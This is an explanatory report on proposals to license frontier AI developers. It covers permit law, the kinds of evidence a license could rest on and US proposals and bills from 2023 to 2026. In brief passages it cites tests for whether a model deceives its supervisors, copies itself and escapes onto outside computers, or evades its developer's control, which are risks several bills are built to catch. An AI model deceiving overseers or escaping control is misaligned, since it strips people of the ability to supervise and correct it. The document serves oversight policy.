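# Licensing Frontier AI Developers: The Proposals and What a License Would Rest On

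## What is a license, and what could one for AI developers rest on?

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Doctors and lawyers need one to practice, and companies need one to run a nuclear reactor or sell a vaccine. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the firms building the most advanced artificial intelligence should need one as well, and American legislators, companies and scholars have debated the idea since. Congress has not enacted such a requirement. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum on federal agencies' existing powers, a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Meanwhile, the executive branch has begun to clear new models before their release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump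 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* criticizes this practice as licensing in all but name.

### What makes a permission a license

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit by six features: a statute confers the power, expressly or by implication; an administrative agency exercises it; the agency has discretion; a court can review what the agency does; the outcome is an affirmative grant of permission; and the statute would otherwise prohibit the permitted act. Anything with all six is a permit, whatever its name. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" even more broadly, to include certificates, charters, memberships and even registrations, so long as they are a form of permission (U.S. Code, 2020).

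Permits also differ in whether they allow an activity by default. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit, an agency approves a whole class of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the class may go ahead unless the agency withdraws the approval. Under a specific permit, the activity is unlawful until the agency has reviewed the individual applicant's facts and approved it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, makes the same distinction in *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015). Case-by-case review is a greater burden for everyone, and Biber and Ruhl think it is justified mainly where an activity can do great harm or great good. People who propose licenses for AI developers nearly always mean specific permits.

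Proposals for regulating AI often mix licensing with other instruments. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between them. Disclosure gives information to the public, as when a company that sells shares must publish its accounts. Registration gives information to the government. Most drug factories that supply the American market must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the FDA warns that registration does not mean approval of the factory or its products. In an audit, somebody checks a company's claims against a standard, as an outside accountant does with published accounts. Enforcement after the fact lets sellers act first and punishes violations later. The United States regulates pet food this way. According to an older FDA fact sheet, the agency approves the additives but not the food, though it can take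 action against a product that breaks the law.

A vaccine manufacturer, by comparison, sends the FDA its laboratory and clinical studies, information about the company and a draft label. It may not sell the vaccine until the agency has finished its review, which can include a visit to the plant.

Registration and disclosure rules can overlap with licensing. A person who agrees to work for a foreign government may not start lobbying for it without first registering with the Justice Department, so registration too can make an activity unlawful until the department receives a form, though no official has to deliberate over it. Where officials do deliberate, a "registration" can in effect be a license. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, weighs the costs and benefits of a pesticide before registering it. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty can also be so expensive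 to meet that it shuts out most companies as effectively as a license would.

The case for licensing is that it can prevent violations, while penalties come after them, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest AI activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

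### Models, compute, weights and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarize case law and answer questions about chemistry. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of this kind, under which a model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear. Anderljung, Barnhart and their co-authors also require that the model could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. They concede that their wording is too imprecise for a statute.

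Legislators who want a precise criterion tend to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A typical threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take a little under four months. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, which makes it useful as a first filter. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better data and algorithms can raise a model's abilities without more compute. Guha and colleagues cite research in which small models gained abilities once confined to large ones.

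Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them, using vast quantities of data, until the model performs well. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid to train it. Regulators cannot recall copies that have been posted online. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

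An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might try to get working instructions for a chemical weapon out of it, or check whether it deceives the people supervising it. The result depends on how hard they try, because further training, better prompts or a connection to other software can bring out abilities that a first round of testing missed. It also depends on what they compare the model with. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do without the model.

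### Four families of evidence

Nuclear power shows how one license can rest on several kinds of evidence. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues an operating license, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. The same rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) requires the applicant to be technically and financially qualified and to have met separate requirements on financial protection. Issuing the license must also not harm the common defense and security. Electric utilities are exempt from the finding on financial qualification. A newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR combines the same kinds of findings. An applicant must meet every requirement that applies, so strong finances cannot make up for an unsafe reactor.

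Criteria for an AI license can be grouped in much the same way. Some concern the model, and the rest, called structural criteria, concern the developer's security, its owners and managers, and its finances.

The agency would receive evidence about the model in an evaluation report covering which version the testers examined, which safeguards were switched on, what the testers tried and what they found. The agency could rerun the tests or send in outside experts. Anderljung and colleagues sketch how results might lead to a decision.

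- If the assessment finds severe risk extremely unlikely, the developer releases the model with no extra restrictions.
- If it finds no severe risk but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer limits who may receive the weights and watches closely for a period, perhaps twelve months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, release goes ahead behind safeguards such as identity checks on customers.
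- If severe risks remain that nobody can reduce with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model and considers deleting it.

Security evidence addresses a different risk, that someone will steal the model's weights, possibly before any release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests conditions such as secure facilities, limits on access to the model, programs against insider threats and hardware-based protection for the weights. The developer would file a security plan. Inspectors would then walk through the data center, read the access logs and hire security testers to try to break in. They could do most of this before the model exists.

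Regulators of professions and banks have long checked the people behind an application. Would-be lawyers must pass a character check, and in some states an official interviews people who want a gun license. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a fit-and-proper test, which checks that owners and managers are honest, competent and financially sound. The file would hold ownership records, background checks and the company's rules on who can halt a release. It could also hold a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment from before each training run, two practices that Anderljung and colleagues list as possible conditions of a license. Documents are weak evidence of how people behave under pressure, so an inspector would also want to talk to the staff, preferably without their managers present.

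Money is the easiest of the four to document. Audited accounts show whether a company can keep paying for guards and testers. Financial assurance, such as an insurance policy, a bond or a parent company's guarantee, shows that someone will pay if the model does harm. An examiner would confirm with the insurer that the policy is in force and then read the exclusions, because a policy that looks generous may not cover the harm in question.

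### One developer, from application to suspension

Larkmoor, a hypothetical company, wants to train a frontier model and sell access to it. How many licenses it needs depends on the design of the regime. Smith divides the work into setting up the hardware, training and deployment, each of which could require a license. In his example, Microsoft would need one for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. He also describes simpler versions, such as a single license that the developer obtains at the outset and must keep in good standing, or a deployment license for which the agency reviews how the developer trained the model. Larkmoor is subject to the three-license version and rents its chips from a cloud company with a licensed data center.

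Larkmoor first applies for a development license. It files its security plan, ownership records, accounts and a schedule of the tests it intends to run. It has no model yet, so instead of test results it can offer at most a forecast from smaller models. Review then follows the usual course for a specific permit, as Biber and Ruhl describe it. Officials assess the file, negotiate terms with the applicant, seek public comments and issue an order, which a court may review.

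The order grants the license on conditions. Some may be principles, such as a duty to keep the system safe and secure, and others may be rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. Schuett and colleagues find that rules give a developer more certainty and are easier for an agency to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. When training ends, Larkmoor applies again, this time for a deployment license, and the file now includes the evaluation report.

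Inspection continues for as long as the license lasts. Larkmoor reports incidents, monitors how customers use the model and admits inspectors. It also keeps changing the product, which makes AI a poor fit for licensing. Guha and colleagues ask how substantial an update must be before the developer has to apply again. The FDA has faced the same problem with medical devices that contain AI, and has been testing plans under which the first approval also covers a limited set of later changes.

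In the second year, an inspector finds that former employees' accounts can still open the folder with the weights. The agency suspends the development license, and Larkmoor must stop training until it proves that it has closed the accounts. If its managers had known and lied, the agency might have revoked the license outright. Some months later, outside researchers find that the released model gives real help to people who attack power grids. The agency suspends the deployment license too, and Larkmoor switches off the service, which it can do because the model runs on machines it controls. If Larkmoor had published the weights, the order would bind only Larkmoor, and other people's copies would keep running. In federal law, the term "licensing" covers the grant, renewal, denial, suspension and revocation of a license.

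### Where testing comes in

Larkmoor lost its development license because of a security fault and its deployment license because of a problem with its model. Checking the company's security, management and insurance would not have revealed the problem with the model. If structural criteria cannot settle whether a particular model is safe to release, does the license ultimately depend on testing?

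Some regimes rely largely on conditions that the holder must meet. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins register with the government, follow rules on handling, have the people with access vetted and submit to inspection. But the government has already listed which organisms are dangerous, and no such listing exists for a newly trained model, which is a reason to test it. However, Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy, and that leading developers were still discovering safety problems after release. Guha and colleagues add a difficulty that better science may not remove. A crash test is useful because it imitates the crashes that cars actually have, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use for a tester to imitate.

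*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research, says that a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency, along with clear eligibility criteria or standards for pre-market evaluations. This wording leaves both routes open. According to the brief, either would take months, if not years, to establish.

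## What did the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 ask developers to show?

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for artificial intelligence. Altman testified alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a founder of AI companies, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and asked whether the makers of AI tools should need one too. Altman and Marcus wanted an agency that could license developers, but Montgomery did not. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that they also disagreed about what a developer should have to prove.

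### Three answers at one hearing

Altman's opening statement suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman proposed three. The first was an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. The second was a set of safety standards focused on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. The third was to have independent experts audit whether the model met the standards, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

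Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models a licensing law would cover. Altman thought a training-compute threshold would be the easiest to write, though the government would have to move it as algorithms improved. He preferred a capability threshold because he considered it more accurate, and offered two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, and one that can help create novel biological agents. A regulator using a capability threshold would need evaluations twice, first to find out whether a developer needs a license and then to decide whether to grant it. The regulator also couldn't apply the threshold before training, when there is no model to test, yet Altman wanted to license development as well as release. He told Senator Josh Hawley that the important thing was standards "that a model needs to pass before training". He may have meant tests of the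 current model before a company trains the next one.

Altman did not think the models of 2023 needed licensing. He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He also wanted to spare startups, researchers and open-source projects. At the hearing he named no license condition about how a developer protects its model weights, who controls the developer, or whether the developer could pay for damage.

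Marcus modeled his proposal on the FDA. To get a license, a developer would make a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and explain why the system's benefits outweigh its harms. Scientists from outside the company would judge whether the developer had addressed enough of the risks. Whether a developer needed a license would depend on the number of users. Marcus objected to releasing a system to 100 million people without outside review, but thought a company might release it to a million or ten million people and find the problems early. He also wanted an agency that would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them.

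Marcus gave an example of a risk that a review of the model alone could miss. OpenAI had released plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software, and within weeks outsiders had built Auto-GPT, a program that let a model use the internet and write code with little supervision. He thought an outside agency should have received reassurance about cybersecurity before such a release. He also pointed out that if the test questions, or similar material, are in the training data, a good score may show only that the model has memorized the answers. Examiners would therefore have to know what a developer trained its model on before they could interpret the results.

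Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM calls precision regulation. Congress would define the riskiest uses, and companies would have to assess the impact of their systems in those uses, test them for bias and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. She favored this approach partly because existing regulators had said they could already act within their own fields, and she did not want to delay them by creating a new agency. When Graham pressed her on whether developers should need a license to produce AI tools, she said that for some tools they potentially should.

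Senator Chris Coons replied that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono made the more basic objection that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. A rule on uses works best when somebody has decided on the use in advance, as when a bank buys software to screen loan applicants. It is less effective against a customer who misuses a general-purpose model, which is the case licensing is supposed to address. Unlike the other two witnesses, Montgomery said that companies working with AI should appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, but she did not propose making either a condition of a license.

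### Matheny on theft

Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the Defense Department, had called for licensing a month earlier. On April 19, 2023, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country needed "a licensing regime, a governance system of guardrails" covering models and the computing power behind them (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He feared that foreign governments or criminals would steal American models and use them to develop cyberweapons and biological weapons. He wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to demand guarantees of security before deployment. He did not say which agency would decide or what would count as a guarantee. Later in the hearing, he said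 the best argument for a pause in AI development was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity.

His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), proposed no license for developers. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report large projects. His examples were clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters, or weights. He also suggested that the Defense Department write security requirements into its contracts with AI developers and make cloud companies check who their customers are. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to require reports on large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January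 2025.

Matheny's statement listed "potential moon shots" that the government might fund, including ways of evaluating safety and security before deployment that were general enough to work across many AI systems. So Altman was proposing to make release depend on a kind of test that Matheny, four weeks earlier, had classed as an ambitious research goal.

By August, Matheny was recommending oversight of hardware, training and deployment. GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) reported his argument that a federal regulator could track and license large concentrations of AI chips, because so few companies can afford them. A regulator can count chips without knowing what a model can do, but the count shows only who is able to train a powerful model. The regulator would still need another basis for setting the conditions of a license to hold chips.

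### Microsoft's two licenses

The week after Altman testified, Microsoft endorsed his call for licensing in a white paper, *Governing AI* (2023). It was the most detailed company proposal and divided the criteria between two licenses, both under a new regulator.

Developers would need the first license to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. They would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, including any dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have internal and external experts test the model extensively before release. The process would include several checkpoints. How widely a developer could deploy the model would depend on the level of risk and on how well users and regulators could manage the remaining risk. Microsoft would start by using compute to decide which models to cover, but it thought this measure was imperfect and would not last, so it would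 replace it with a threshold based on capabilities as soon as possible.

Operators of the data centers that test or run these models would need the second license. To qualify, they would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. Once licensed, they would exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator. In sensitive cases they would verify who was using the model, much as banks must identify their customers. They might also have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Developers could run their models only in licensed data centers, but they could build their own if they met the standards. Microsoft operates such data centers and might have gained from standards that smaller competitors could not afford to meet.

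Nearly all the conditions of the data center license are structural. To release a model, however, a developer would need the other license, which rested mainly on risk assessment and testing. Microsoft conceded in its white paper that even after rigorous testing, it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's capabilities only from controlled releases to users. It therefore wanted monitoring to continue after release. Congress did not create the regulator or the licenses.

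### A license for dominant platforms

The senators' first licensing bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, relied on different evidence. Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced it on July 27, 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things*, the bill would have created a federal commission with an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. It was aimed at the largest online companies, and a summary from Graham's office names Facebook, Google and Amazon. These companies would have needed a license to operate, and the government could have revoked it for repeated violations, which The Hill described as anticompetitive conduct and conduct that harms consumers.

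The bill also contained rules on ownership and management, summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023 including ownership rule*. The operator of a dominant platform would have to be owned by American citizens or have an American subsidiary with noncitizens in fewer than half of its board seats. No citizen of a foreign adversary could be a director of the subsidiary. If citizens of a foreign adversary made up more than 10 percent of the owners, the operator would have to wall off certain internal data. Officials could check compliance with these rules using share registers and passports.

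Graham had asked in May for an agency that would license AI tools, but his own bill required licenses only for dominant platforms. A developer that did not run one could have trained the most capable model in the world without a license. Google would have needed a license regardless of how dangerous its models were. The bill shows that Congress can write a licensing requirement that involves no evaluation of a model. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no action after the Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

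### Frameworks and a model bill

Senator Richard Blumenthal had chaired the May hearing, with Hawley as the senior Republican. At another hearing that July, Blumenthal listed the standards on which he thought agreement was forming. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*, he called for a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, and for testing and audits by objective third parties or, preferably, a new government body.

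In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a license from it. To hold the license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. This is closer than Altman's proposal to licensing the company itself, because an auditor can check whether a risk management program exists and whether employees follow it. The framework, which did not become law, did not cover what would happen if a company with excellent programs produced a model that did badly in its tests.

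Two more proposals appeared in April 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency and classified AI systems by level of concern. Developers of high-concern systems would have needed a permit from the agency both before training and before release, and would have had to persuade the agency that the system posed no unacceptable risk to public security. No member of Congress sponsored the bill.

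The other proposal came from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent. Their framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A press release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, says it would apply to the very largest and most advanced models, most of which did not yet exist, and that an agency or coordinating body would oversee hardware, development and deployment. Under the framework, developers would have to follow cybersecurity standards during development and obtain a license before deployment. The license would depend on an evaluation of the model's safeguards against the four threats, and would set how widely the developer could share the model. For example, a low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might be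 limited to vetted customers.

### From a license to a veto

Eight months later, the same four senators, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill but dropped the license. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), introduced on December 19, would have required developers to notify the government before deployment and given the government the power to forbid it.

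The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either broadly capable or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. The condition about American users is odd because, read literally, it excludes a model that a company has trained but not yet made available to anyone, although the bill elsewhere counts a company as a covered developer once it starts a training run.

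A developer would first have had to follow two sets of standards and report to the new office on how it carried them out. One set covered red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and other ways of reducing risk during training. The other covered cybersecurity, to protect model weights and other sensitive information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have developed or chosen the cybersecurity standards with the National Security Agency and other bodies.

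Before deploying the model, the developer would have run an evaluation that the office had designed, and sent in the results with a written notice. The evaluation would have measured the model against a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model. Anderljung, Barnhart and their co-authors recommend the same comparison for deciding what counts as dangerous. The office could not have required tests for any other kind of risk, including Altman's example of a model that manipulates people.

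The official in charge could then have decided whether to open a review, which would have had to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. Staff would have scored the evaluation results against standard rubrics, decided whether the developer had reduced the risks enough, and checked that it was complying with the rest of the act. If the model still posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the official could have prohibited its deployment. The developer would have received an explanation and could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

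Under Biber and Ruhl's definition, this is not a permit, because it lacks an affirmative grant of permission. If the office did nothing, the developer could go ahead. The bill did not say that a developer had to wait out the 90 days, though it let the Secretary set timelines by regulation. The difference might have been small in practice, since few companies would launch a product that the government could forbid a month later. It still matters a good deal in law, because an understaffed office could halt releases under a true license but would have delayed nobody under S. 5616.

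The bill is also the clearest example from these two years of how structural criteria and testing can play different roles. A developer that protected its weights poorly would have broken the law and faced fines of up to $1 million a day. But the section on prohibiting deployment gave only one ground, that the model posed insufficiently mitigated risks, and excellent security would not have made up for bad test results. A developer with poor security and good test results could have paid its fines and released the model, unless the office treated the danger of theft as a risk posed by the model or the Attorney General persuaded a court to step in.

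The bill also would have required owners to report the location of any data center able to perform 10^20 operations a second, fast enough for a training run to cross the bill's compute threshold in less than twelve days. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have had to identify their foreign customers and the people who ultimately own those customers. The bill had no comparable requirement for the developer's owners. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it expired with that Congress two weeks later, so the bills of 2025 and 2026 had to start the legislative process again.

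### Which criteria the proposals used

The table sorts what the witnesses, Microsoft and the senators asked for into the four families of evidence. A dash means the proposal did not make that kind of evidence a condition for permission.

| Proposal | Permission for | The model | Security | Owners, managers and governance | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developing and releasing models above a threshold | Tests and independent audits | – | – | – |
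| Marcus, May 2023 | Release to very large numbers of people | Safety case and outside review | – | – | – |
| Matheny, April 2023 (oral) | Sharing or deploying models above a size and capability | – | Guarantees before deployment | – | – |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Developing and deploying models; running data centers | Risk assessment and tests | Cyber and physical security of data centers | – | – |
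| Graham and Warren, July 2023 | Operating a dominant platform | – | – | Ownership, directors, record of violations | – |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Developing general-purpose or high-risk models | Tests before deployment | – | Risk management, data governance, incident reporting | – |
| Romney and colleagues, April 2024 | Deploying the largest models | Evaluation of safeguards | Cybersecurity standards | – | – |
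| S. 5616, December 2024 | No permission needed, but the government may forbid deployment | Evaluation on the office's own design | Standards backed by fines | – | – |

Evidence about the model appears in six of the eight rows. In the proposals that would have controlled the release of a particular model, this evidence usually determined whether the model could be released. Matheny is the main exception, and he did not define his guarantees of security. Security appears in half the rows, often as a duty alongside the decision on release. Only two proposals covered the company's owners or internal organization, and one of them was not about frontier models.

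The last column is empty because none of the eight proposals asked a developer to carry insurance or show that it could pay damages. Hawley did suggest in May 2023 that Congress could skip the agency and give people harmed by AI a right to sue. He argued that regulated companies usually end up controlling their regulators, while the threat of a large lawsuit would make developers careful. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Neither mentioned that a lawsuit is worth little if the defendant cannot pay.

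The proposals emphasized testing but did not settle what counted as passing. Altman offered to send Kennedy's office a list of suitable tests. Blumenthal and Hawley required a testing program without setting a standard for it. S. 5616 came closest. It used what a person can do without the model as a baseline, but it left the rubrics to an office that did not yet exist and gave that office a year to write them.

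## Which powers to approve or refuse do the bills of 2025 and 2026 contain?

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, comes closest to the license that Altman suggested in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Most of the other federal bills and drafts of 2025 and 2026 would let a developer go ahead unless the government intervenes. They differ on who tests the model and how serious the danger must be before an official can act. By early December 2026, none of them had become law.

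### A testing program without a passing mark

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a license for developers in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025, but it has not passed. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's main feature, an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. Every developer whose systems cross a compute threshold would have to join and submit its models for testing before putting them on the market. The department is used to classified work because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

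The bill would bar a developer from deploying a covered system unless it takes part in the program and hands over what the department requests, which could include code, training data and model weights. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. However, a developer that submits its model and answers every request has complied even if the results are alarming, and the bill gives the department no power to refuse deployment because of them. Officials might gain some leverage by asking for more material, since a developer that has not answered is in breach. But the bill does not have officials decide whether to grant or withhold permission, a step Biber and Ruhl treat as essential to a permit.

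Hawley and Blumenthal left that decision for later. The department would use what it learned from testing to propose a permanent framework to Congress, and the proposal could include licensing. One argument for testing first is that S. 5616, the Senate bill of December 2024, would have let a new office forbid releases based on tests that were still immature. But until Congress acted on the proposal, the department could discover that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to keep it off the market.

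The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, welcomed the bill as a first step but objected to its timing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out that developers would not have to tell the government anything before training a model or using it internally, so officials could not be sure what companies had built until the companies were ready to deploy it. MIRI expects that the permanent framework would probably cover systems in development, but it wants the testing program to have information about them too. A company can use a new model on its own software long before it sells access, and a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist.

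### FRONTIER licenses the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and that it is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A draft from June, the Great American AI Act, had proposed licensed private assessors called independent verification organizations. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would have licensed these organizations to audit developers. A developer that failed to report a hazard the organizations found would have faced a $1 million penalty.

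FRONTIER would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the biggest developers would each have to retain a verification organization for continuous assessment and give it access to unredacted records at any time. Developers in the tier below would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

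The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an organization seeking a license to file a plan that covers the benchmarks and methods it intends to use, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, how it would keep its methods current, and its staff's technical qualifications. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

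The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the organization lost its independence, departed materially from its plan, or let its methods become obsolete as the technology advanced. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the organization had verified fell short of the required standard, unless the organization showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An organization that stays quiet about a fault therefore risks losing its license, which should offset some of the temptation to please the developer that hired it. Organizations may also make very long lists of recommendations to protect themselves.

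A model reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Marcus asked for much the same in 2023, except that he wanted the developer to make the case before release. This standard allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one. It also requires an assessor to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of mass death, and the definition gives no common unit for doing so.

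Nothing in this process would delay or block a release. A developer would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks before or when it deploys the model, and would not need to wait for a reply. A verification organization that considers a model an imminent catastrophic risk could not stop its release, but would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

### When Commerce could step in under FRONTIER

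The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, including the stages that MIRI found missing from S. 2938. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, and the developer could contest it at a hearing and in court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

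Whether the Secretary can act depends mostly on the definition of catastrophic risk. The bill defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
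- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under these limits, the Secretary could not suspend a model for helping criminals steal $1,000 from each of two million people, a total of $2 billion, if the thefts were separate incidents. The bill's exemption for publicly available information is narrow, however. It covers information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, but other foundation models do not count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not defend a dangerous model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

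The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary act as soon as a risk of catastrophic harm exists, even if the harm itself might be a year away. A court might interpret "imminent" more strictly.

Even when a developer's security is poor, the Secretary's power to suspend a model depends on evidence about the model. Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, let former employees keep accounts that could open the folder with its weights. Under FRONTIER, if somebody had used one of those accounts to access the weights, Larkmoor would have to report a critical safety incident. If nobody had, Larkmoor might only have broken its own safety framework, which could cost it up to $1 million a day. To suspend the model, the Secretary would need to find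 a catastrophic risk. Poor security could contribute to that finding, because the definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model. But the model would also have to be capable of one of the things on the list, and somebody would have to test it for that.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill would require the larger developers to join a public registry and disclose their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the company), at least to the Commerce Department. The bill's emergency power does not depend on who those owners are. The essay concludes that the government would receive a lot of information but could still act only on large events. It points out that three of the four triggers for reporting a critical safety incident require no actual harm.

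Trahan announced a revised bill on November 19, 2026, releasing a new summary and promising the full text later (Targeted News Service). The clearest change is that the revision does not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers where catastrophic risk is concerned, a provision aimed at laws such as California's SB 53. The revision keeps the regulator in the Commerce Department, the verification organizations and the power to block dangerous models. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined it.

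### MONITOR requires approval first

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime for advanced models, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the system of evaluations, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. The bill would leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues add that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

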